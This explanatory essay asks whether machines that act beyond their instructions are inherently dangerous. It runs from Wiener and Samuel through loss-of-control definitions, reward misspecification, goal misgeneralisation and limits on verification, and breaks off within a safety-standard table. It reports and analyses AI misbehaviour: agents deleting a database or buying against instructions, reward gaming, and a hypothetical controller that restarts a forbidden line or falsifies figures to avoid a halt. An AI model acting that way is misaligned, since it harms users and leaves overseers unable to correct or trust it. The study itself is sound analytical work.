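# Is it inherently dangerous to build machines that can act beyond their instructions?

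## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

A machine acts beyond its instructions when it does something they neither called for nor clearly covered. Since the 1940s, people have argued that this ability in itself makes a machine dangerous to whoever builds it. The argument developed in discussions of programs that played board games. It now concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools that change things outside the system. Incidents with such agents in 2026 have made the argument a practical matter. The builder is the organisation that designs and trains a system, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it tasks. The system's instructions are whatever any of them has told it to do or not to do.

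The classic statement comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *The Machine Age*, Wiener (1949) wrote that if people build machines that learn from experience, each degree of independence they give the machines "is a degree of possible defiance" of human wishes. Hardly anyone read the essay at the time. Vice reported that the New York Times had planned to publish it but mishandled it, and that the typescript stayed at MIT for six decades until the newspaper printed extracts.

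In the sentence, Wiener uses "degree" because the danger grows with the freedom the builder grants, and "possible" because he isn't predicting that any machine will defy anyone. The essay also ends by allowing that humble people could live well with the help of machines, so he was warning builders rather than telling them not to build.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Wiener (1960) made the fuller case eleven years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and that people can therefore correct a man-made machine at any moment. His main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM.

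The program looked several moves ahead, scored each board position it could reach, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always give the strongest reply. The score was mostly a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures some feature of the board, such as the balance of pieces, and each w sets how much that feature counts. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a long, untidy list of features that might matter. For most of these features, the program learned the weights from play, including whether a feature was good or bad. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program could play a better game than the person who had written it.

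Wiener took this to mean that such programs "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". This is an overstatement. Samuel had lost some games of checkers, but he could still switch the computer off, and Wiener later acknowledged that he could win again after some study and practice. Samuel had lost the ability to predict what his program would do. That is less serious than losing control, but the rest of Wiener's case depends on it.

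A second argument in the 1960 paper is about time. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand every element of any machine's behaviour, but they may not manage it until after the machine has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, a working off switch is no help to an operator who doesn't know that he needs to use it. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory doesn't have to run at electronic speed for this to happen, as long as the bottles pile up before the owner learns that they can't be sold.

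The remaining part of the argument, a comparison with slavery, is the weakest. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Clever Greek slaves, he thought, must often have managed their duller Roman masters. The comparison assumes what it needs to prove, since a Greek slave had wishes of his own before he met his master, and a machine may have none. A plainer version of the argument avoids this problem. To carry out an order intelligently, an assistant has to decide what the order means in circumstances that the person giving it never considered. Whoever delegates that decision accepts that the assistant may decide differently than they would have.

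Wiener's paper appeared when computers were spreading quickly. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later, and treats the paper as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, replied in the same journal four months later. He agreed that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations and may be dangerous when they do, but he denied that they have originality or a will of their own.

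Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In his view, a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, produces only what people put into it. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel never came to share Wiener's alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) still found an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in Wiener's later writings. He preferred Wiener's view from 1952, that those dangers came from human stupidity. He thought Wiener became alarmed only later, but Wiener's unpublished 1949 essay already contained the line about defiance.

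The dispute goes back to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered one version of this claim, that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines often surprised him. Knowing some facts, he argued, does not mean seeing everything that follows from them. He also proposed building a machine that starts with a few rules and revises them as it learns, which widens the gap between what the builder wrote and what the machine does. Creative Computing (1977) published a later form of the same answer, that being able to write general rules for adaptive behaviour does not enable a programmer to understand where they will lead after millions of operations in contact with a changing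 environment.

Most of this dispute is about what it means to "put in" something. Samuel was right that everything his program did was caused by what he gave it and the games it played. He was also right about the goal, as his own paper demonstrates. One term in the scoring formula, the balance of pieces, had a sign that he fixed by hand. If that sign is reversed, the program plays to lose its pieces, and learning makes it better at losing them. No amount of experience would have changed the sign. But a person can put something into a program without knowing all that will come of it. Wiener remarked a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.* that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

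Samuel's reply also applies less well to today's AI models, for a reason he partly anticipated. In his 1959 paper, he distinguished two routes to machine learning. One trains a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, and should lead to general-purpose learning machines. The other builds a highly organised program that can learn only certain specific things. He took the second route because the first was not yet feasible. Today's AI models come from the first. Their builders choose the training data and the measure of success but don't give them a list of features to weigh, so the builders would recognise much less of the output as something they had put in.

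A more serious problem for Samuel is that Wiener's worst cases would remain even if every machine pursued only the goal its programmer gave it, because they don't require the machine to have a will. The bottle factory does what its owner asked. So does the learning machine that Wiener imagined in charge of nuclear weapons. It is trained on war games whose rules for victory leave out national survival, so it wins by those rules but the country does not survive. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it is running, they had better make certain that the purpose they have given it is what they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Samuel had shown where the purpose comes from, but not that programmers write down the right one, and the goal a builder can measure is often only a stand-in for what the builder wants.

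### The argument in numbered premises

Neither man set the reasoning out step by step. Doing so makes it easier to see how much work each part has to do.

1. The system can act beyond its instructions.
2. Some of the actions it could take in this way would do harm.
3. The builder cannot foresee those actions or stop them in time.
4. The system has enough reach for the harm to be serious.

Therefore, building the system endangers its builder.

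Wiener supports the first premise with the checkers program, the second with the bottle factory, the third with the difference in time scales and the fourth with the nuclear button, but he has no single machine that satisfies all four. The checkers program existed and surprised its author, Samuel, but it could act only on a board of 32 playing squares and could do nothing worse to him than win. The war machine would have had more than enough power to do harm, but it was imaginary. For the argument to apply to a particular system, all four premises must be true of that system.

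They also have to be true of the same actions. Many of the moves Samuel's program made were unforeseen, but none was harmful, while a power saw without a guard can do harm that everyone foresees. The first half of premise 3 adds something to premise 2 only when an action is harmful and the builder has failed to anticipate it. The second half matters just as much, because a builder who can halt any action before it does damage does not need to predict it. A builder who can predict a harmful action may be able to design the system to prevent it. Premise 3 is true only of builders who can neither predict harmful actions nor halt them in time, so evidence that a system is unpredictable is not enough to establish it.

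Premises 1 to 4 don't specify who suffers the serious harm, but the conclusion specifies the builder. The argument therefore also needs a premise that the builder is among those harmed. Wiener's factory owner ruins himself, but in the war game the harm falls on a whole nation, most of whom had no part in the programming.

### What "inherently" could mean

People who say it is inherently dangerous to build machines that can act beyond their instructions may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

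The strongest version of the claim is that any machine that can act beyond its instructions will eventually cause harm. This is false, and Samuel's program is a counterexample. The claim might still be true of a narrower class, such as very capable systems with wide access to the world, but then the danger would come from their capability and access, and someone would have to show that these make harm inevitable.

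A more modest claim is that a hazard, meaning a capacity to cause harm, is always present. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A tank of petrol is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk from it depends on who smokes nearby and whether anyone checks the seals. The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply probability by loss, so a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing £1 million is an expected loss of £1,000 a year. A certain loss of £1,000 a year gives the same figure, but a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost £1 million has good reason to fear the one-in-a-thousand chance more. Expected loss is therefore a poor guide to harms from which nobody recovers.

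The most important claim for policy is that the risk cannot be reduced to an acceptable level. This is much harder to establish than the existence of a hazard. Anyone who makes the claim has to say what level of risk is acceptable, and to whom, and then show that no available safeguard would achieve it, not even a crude one such as strictly limiting what the system can act on.

Wiener mostly stood by the hazard claim. He would "very much hate" to take the first trial ride in an automatically steered car unless it had a handle by which he could take over, which suggests he thought human control would reduce the danger. But he came close to saying that some of the risk is irreducible. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, because they know the danger of an explosion. He argued that such fail-safe devices are of very little value against a danger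 that nobody has recognised yet. This is a good reason to doubt any safeguard that consists of a list of known failures. It is a weaker objection to measures that limit every action, foreseen or not, which Wiener did not discuss at any length.

### Four ways of going beyond instructions

Premise 1 is also ambiguous. Suppose the owner of Wiener's bottle factory has told its modern controller to make as many bottles as possible this month and to leave line 3 switched off while engineers repair it.

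Suppose a conveyor jams and the controller sends the bottles along another belt, though its owner gave it no instructions about jams. People who buy such a machine are paying for this ability to fill gaps in its instructions sensibly, so that they don't have to specify everything.

The controller might also go on making bottles after the last customer has cancelled, until the warehouse is full. It would still be acting within its instructions, since the words covered every bottle, but it would have gone beyond what the owner meant by them. Jinn, enchanted brooms and monkeys' paws cause harm in the same way in the stories that Wiener liked to retell.

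If the controller starts line 3 because output is lagging, it has crossed a stated limit. The behaviour is unauthorised, meaning outside the scope that the person in charge granted. It might do no harm if the engineers had finished and gone home, but it could injure an engineer who still had an arm in the machinery.

Or the controller falsifies the stock figures so that the owner will not order a halt. This is working against the builder, or here the deployer, and it differs from the earlier cases because it undermines the means of correction. The owner could stop the overproduction and the use of line 3, but will not know there is anything to stop if the figures are false.

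Samuel's denial that machines have a will matters mainly in this last case, and even there it settles less than he thought. A controller could falsify the figures simply because output stays higher when nobody interferes, and that would be a subsidiary intention in his sense. The warehouse could become overfull whether or not the machine has a will.

Writers on this subject often show that a system is capable of the first kind of behaviour and then draw conclusions about the last. A system that can improvise around a jammed conveyor has some room for manoeuvre, and on Wiener's principle, room for manoeuvre makes defiance possible. But we cannot learn from a definition how often defiance actually occurs, or in which of these forms.

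### Loss of control

Policy documents usually discuss the danger as loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system, but their definitions differ on where it begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the leading definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses the term only for systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

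The two definitions differ widely. If a model cheats to get a high score on a test, its user has failed to direct it reliably, so the European wording, read literally, already covers the case. The other definition does not, because the user can stop the test. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 is broader than either. It counts a system as out of control if, among other things, the system operates beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended. That would include an assistant that did a harmless and welcome job nobody had planned for, so premise 1 alone would be enough to prove a loss of control.

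Stix and colleagues proposed to sort the cases by degree. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to put a price on the damage. The result is a scale with three steps:

- Deviation covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily, below about $1.4 billion. That figure is the US government's 2011 threshold for calling a cyberattack on data a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Their examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
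- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, such as a system that locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until someone pulls it offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and total, with human extinction as the main case. It accounts for the other four.

They would not call deviation loss of control, and argue that the European code should not either, since it lists loss of control among risks to the whole EU market. That is a sensible way to reserve alarm for the cases that warrant it. But the boundary is less precise than the dollar figure suggests. The scale is supposed to measure both how severe a harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, but for lack of better data the team used one estimate of economic damage for both. Their chart therefore has no place for a harm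 that does little economic damage but cannot be stopped, or for one that is ruinous but brief. The first kind matters a good deal here, because a small failure that nobody can correct may be an early form of a large one. The team also say that some deviations could be "canaries in the coal mine".

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the literature discusses losing control without first defining control. By their definition, people are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it, and systems far short of superhuman intelligence can cause this. The definition also implies that control comes in levels. The owner whose controller restarts line 3 has lost control of one production line for an afternoon but still runs the business,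 while the owner who finds out about the unsold bottles six months late has lost the business. Wiener's conclusion that the builder is in danger requires a loss of the second kind, at a level the builder cannot do without.

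## Can builders specify or predict everything a system will do?

The first half of premise 3 is that the builder cannot foresee the system's harmful actions. Builders could try to get around this problem in two ways. They could write instructions that cover every case, leaving the system nothing to decide. Or they could let the system decide, but work out what it will do before they run it.

### Why instructions have gaps

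Economists and lawyers have long studied the first approach, because people who hire others face the same difficulty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's objective with the contract between someone who wants a job done and the person who agrees to do it. In theory, the two could sign a complete contract, which would set the reward for every action in every state of the world. Even simple contracts fall well short of this in practice. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions that both sides assume: the seller need not deliver if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

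Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and most of these also apply to the reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's actions. Drafters cannot think of every contingency, and trying to think of more would not be worth the extra work. They care about some things that no court could verify, just as builders care about some things that no known technique can turn into a signal for a machine to learn from. Sometimes drafters leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate, and a builder may likewise plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

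OpenAI ran into such a gap when it trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system learned to score highly by circling among the targets that earned points, without ever finishing the race. Points were a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the builder wants. Once the designers had seen this, they could easily have changed the reward, and the same is true of most known gaps, but builders can't fix gaps that nobody has found yet.

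Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Both parties know roughly what people in their trade expect after a hurricane, and a court can settle the matter if they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems should learn to draw on law and custom too. Language models now do this to some extent, because they learn from human writing much of what people leave unsaid. But a system that fills gaps is acting beyond its instructions, so the ability that is supposed to make it dangerous is also the main remedy for incomplete instructions.

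### Words, wishes and interests

If a system is to fill gaps, it needs something other than the words to go by. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things that a system could follow, and found a difficulty with each. Here they are for the bottle factory and its controller:

| What the system follows | What the controller might do | The difficulty |
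|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Goes on making bottles after the orders stop | People rarely say all that they mean |
| Expressed intentions | Stops when the orders stop | The owner may intend something foolish or harmful, and cannot direct a very fast system continuously |
| Revealed preferences | Skips maintenance in busy months, because the owner always has | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people often choose badly |
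| Informed preferences | Keeps up maintenance, because the owner would want it if he knew the breakdown rate | The system has to correct what it observes, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | Advises against a night shift that would ruin the owner's health | What is good for the owner may wrong somebody else |
| Values | Refuses to empty waste into the river, though it would save money | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

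Each row after the first avoids some of the problems with the rows above it, but it also leaves more to the system's judgment and makes the system harder to check. The owner can look at a log to see whether the controller started line 3, but no log will show what he would have wanted if he had been better informed. Gabriel favours aligning systems with moral principles that people choose by a fair process. In practice, this could mean following the user's directions within limits that apply regardless of what the user wants.

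Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, made a similar distinction using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, gave this third kind a clearer name, intention-based control. Under delegated control, the car drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

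The first car follows its instructions more closely than the other three, and it is probably the most likely to kill its passenger. Builders therefore cannot make a machine safe just by taking away its initiative. A machine that does only what its instructions require, like the bottle factory, can still do harm where those instructions are wrong or incomplete.

Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that people can keep control or hand it over, but neither choice gives them both control and safety. This follows only if safety has to be perfect. He chose to analyse the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and he holds that only complete safety is enough where human extinction is possible. With less extreme systems, giving up a little control can gain much more safety than he suggests. The car that pulls onto the shoulder departs from the literal order by a few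 seconds and avoids most of the danger. Uuk and colleagues also treat the two middle kinds of control as the ones worth having, and define loss of control as the failure of those two kinds.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, the harm from an incomplete objective has no limit, so it need not be proportional to what the objective omits.

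Suppose, for example, that the owner of the bottle factory cares about output, a, and maintenance, b, and has 10 units of effort to divide between them, so a + b = 10. He values the result at ln(a) + ln(b), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, and running very short of either is disastrous. He tells the machine only to increase output.

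| a | b | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

As b approaches zero, the value falls without limit. But if the machine starts at (1, 9), its first four units of progress raise the value before the next four undo the gain. The machine does the same thing throughout, so its good record up to (5, 5) doesn't help the owner foresee the loss.

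Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective counts only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. They tried every other pair as the objective, and the total eventually became negative each time.

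Their general result concerns a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the machine from raising them all forever. Let U(s) be the value to the person of a state of the world, s. The main condition is that for every number u, the set of feasible states with U(s) ≥ u is compact, which means roughly that it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. Pushing the world far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any value u, however low, a machine that pursues the objective to its limit will leave the person with u or less if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without the condition this harm is not guaranteed.

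The small example shows what each condition contributes:

- The attributes must not be perfect substitutes. If the value were simply a + b, it would stay at 10 however the machine divided the effort, and leaving out b would cost nothing. Diminishing returns of the kind in the table are enough to meet the condition, given some technical assumptions.
- The omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. If safety rules kept maintenance at 1 or above, the value could not drop below 2.20 from a good starting point.
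- The machine must keep going. An instruction to raise a to 5 and then stop would have produced the best possible result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to make the machine leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. Suppose the owner starts at (4, 4) with two units of effort to spare. If the machine raises a to 6 and leaves b alone, the value rises from 2.77 to 3.18, and any gain in the objective is also a gain for the owner. But a real machine would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down.

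The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective periodically so that it always targets what matters most at the time. In the example, the owner would tell the machine to raise a until it reached 5, and then reconsider the objective. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, which is a mathematical version of Wiener's point about time scales. The machine must also not waste resources. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, and the person could be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. Finally, the machine must not prevent the person from changing the objective.

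The theorem applies even to a machine that never acts beyond its instructions. The machine in the example was told to raise a, and it does only that. A machine that noticed the neglected maintenance and stopped to ask about it would be showing initiative, and its owner would be better off. The theorem is good evidence that pursuing an incomplete objective without limit is dangerous, but not that initiative is dangerous.

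An objective can also go wrong by including something it should have left out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give some credit for a useful step on the way to the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1,000 points but is always followed by about 100 steps in which the system can earn nothing. The average is then about 10 points per step. If the builder also gives 50 points, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, for each step spent at the halfway stage, the system earns most by staying there for ever. This result depends on the long delay after each success, and the same mistake might be harmless in a different environment.

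### When a trained system learns the wrong goal

Builders of trained systems cannot even count on a system to pursue the objective they gave it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. Even if the reward is exactly right during training, the system may learn to pursue something else that happened to coincide with the reward.

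Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

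Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. It is a form of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its builder intends. This can happen only if the training is varied enough for the system to learn real skills and some other goal matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Both conditions are common, but they do not guarantee that the system will learn the wrong goal.

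In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. The agent had come to seek keys for their own sake, even though they were an instrumental goal, which is worth seeking only because it helps with another goal.

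The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins placed only within the last fifth, in varying positions. But the researchers knew which coincidence to remove because they had created it. A builder who trains a system on millions of documents or tasks creates many coincidences without knowing it.

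Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every item was factually and logically correct, but the models learned to choose answers by position instead of content, and this changed their behaviour on other data too. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

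Watching a system more closely during training does not solve the problem, because two goals can lead to identical behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. For example, two systems that judge whether code is correct might agree on every program in their training, so that the builder's records would be the same for both, and still disagree about a program written to mislead them.

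There is some evidence that builders can predict a system's behaviour better if they study how training shaped it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

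The agents had fairly consistent preferences. To measure this consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and the scores correctly indicated which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, so the agents were not just looking for whatever resembled their most recent goal. Brown and Young also devised a method that predicted the preferences well from an agent's training history alone, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

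So builders could sometimes have foreseen behaviour that they did not. However, the mazes were only eight squares by eight, and the researchers knew beforehand that they should examine colour and shape. The builder of a large language model does not know beforehand which features to examine. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for goal misgeneralisation as "weakly plausible" because it came from a few narrow experiments. This rating concerns the quality of the evidence and gives little indication of how often the problem occurs.

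### What mathematics rules out

Builders might hope to avoid all this by examining the finished system. They wouldn't need to predict each step, as long as they could establish that it would never do harm. Some researchers think that mathematics rules this out, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on the halting problem. The problem is to find a general method of telling whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that there isn't one, and the proof is short:

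1. Suppose that somebody has written a checker, H, that always gives the right answer for any program and any input.
2. Use H to write a new program, D. It takes the text of any program and asks H whether that program would stop if it had its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs for ever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever. If H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

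This is a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, D is built to differ from every row where that row crosses the diagonal, so D cannot be any of the rows.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check, but whether a program is safe depends on what it does.

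Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Suppose a checker could tell whether any program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a second program that runs T in isolation and then carries out a harmful routine. The second program does harm only if T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, could run any program on any input, and concludes that nobody can guarantee its containment.

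*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that is easier to picture. An AI model contains a copy of the program that its builder uses to verify it. The model runs the copy on itself, and if the copy predicts that the model will behave well, the model behaves badly.

### Why builders do not need a perfect checker

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, replies that the theorem is about a method that would work for every possible program, whereas builders only need to understand the one they are building. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though they have no procedure that can settle every statement.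 Engineers can also write programs in ways that make them easier to check, and have proved that a whole operating system does what its design requires.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a machine for tackling epidemics, poverty or climate change could not do its job under such restrictions. CSER answers that even a very capable system could be designed not to run arbitrary programs. This answer was easier to defend in 2021, because many AI agents now write and run programs as part of their everyday work, and preventing this would remove much of what their users pay for. However, the programs that agents write to do a job are very different from the ones in the proof, which exist only to defeat a checker. A builder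 would have to worry about programs like those in the proof mainly if the system had some reason to evade the check.

A second reply is stronger because it works even for systems that run arbitrary programs. Builders can use a checker that answers only "proved safe" or "don't know", and run only what is proved safe. This is consistent with Rice's theorem. Many compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, already work similarly and reject some code that would have run correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by defining a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. Someone who only wants to avoid harm can drop the second requirement.

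A builder who rejects every system they cannot verify will reject some that are both safe and useful. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents a theorem that a checker for highly expressive systems cannot do all three of the following: avoid every error, approve every safe system, and finish in a reasonable time. The builder who rejects whatever they cannot verify gives up the second. In the extreme case, a checker that rejects everything never approves a dangerous system, but it leaves builders with nothing to use. How much a less extreme checker gives up depends on how many useful systems would pass, which the theorem does not address.

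Builders can also accept some errors. Alfonseca and colleagues write that approximate methods would leave an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Their theorem therefore bears on whether anyone can guarantee zero risk, but builders may still be able to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, unless that level is zero.

### Why large trained networks are hard to check

Melo and colleagues agree that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but argue that builders should construct systems from parts they have already proved safe. They point out that an ordinary neural network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers, always finishes after a fixed amount of computation. The halting problem therefore does not arise, and in principle the builder could try every input. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so a message of 38 characters, at eight bits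 each, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

One suggestion that takes less work is to leave the network alone and check its outputs. A separate program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This takes extra computing time and makes the system less useful whenever the checker is too strict. Somebody also still has to write a checker that can recognise harm, which requires the complete specification that builders do not have.

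Agents make this harder. A network always finishes a single answer, but an agent uses its answers as new inputs and may run indefinitely unless its builder limits the number of steps. A judge that evaluates one output at a time can also approve every step of a harmful plan. In the bottle factory, each order for another thousand bottles looks reasonable on its own.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting systems to finite ones does little to solve the verification problem. He accepts that a builder could in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though in the worst case this would take impossibly long. But no method can verify all finite systems, and if a system can rewrite itself, a certificate for the old version does not cover the new one. He concludes that only a narrow system, one whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate.

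CSER's reply also applies here. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is about a method that would work for every possible self-modification, but a builder can forbid self-modification or require a new proof before each change. He discusses such measures and calls them sacrifices, because each gives up some freedom to change, some speed or some certainty. That is fair, but many builders would gladly make them. His conclusion that a system cannot be both general and certifiably safe depends on defining a general system as one that can modify itself without limit. The more modest practical lesson is that builders have to check a system again whenever they retrain it, and perhaps when they give it new tools or a memory that lasts between tasks.

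For large trained networks, the bigger obstacles are outside these theorems. Engineers could verify an operating system because they could write down exactly what a correct one does, but nobody has written such a definition of harm. A trained network also lacks parts with known jobs that a builder could verify one at a time. Melo and colleagues can prove that a stack of layers will finish because every layer finishes. Harmlessness can't be proved this way, because a network made entirely of harmless additions and multiplications can still output instructions for a poison. Even a complete proof about a network's outputs would leave out their consequences, which depend on who reads the outputs and what machinery receives them.

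More efficient methods of proof would help with the structure of the network, but not with defining harm or predicting its consequences. Builders can sometimes avoid all three obstacles by checking what surrounds the network instead. For example, an electrician can disconnect line 3 and test that it stays off, even though nobody can prove that the factory's controller will never send a command to start it.

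## What separates unforeseen behaviour from dangerous behaviour?

Premise 2 is that some of what a system does beyond its instructions would cause harm. The fact that builders cannot foresee everything does not establish this, though people often infer it because surprises seem dangerous. Car engineers have to distinguish unforeseen situations from dangerous ones, because a driverless car meets situations every day that nobody planned for, and most of them are harmless.

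### Known or unknown, hazardous or not

ISO 21448, an engineering standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, because the specification left something out or the technology isn't good enough for some situations. An older standard covers faults such as a broken sensor. In one of ISO 21448's examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

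The standard sorts driving situations by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the engineers know about them. The same grid works for other machines. Here it is with one case in each cell:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A lane-keeping system sometimes gives the car an unwanted nudge, no stronger than a gust of wind | Robotaxis sometimes drive past stopped school buses |
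| Unknown | A program for the board game Go plays a winning move that no expert expected | An emergency brake will mistake a certain road sign for a vehicle, and nobody has found the sign yet |

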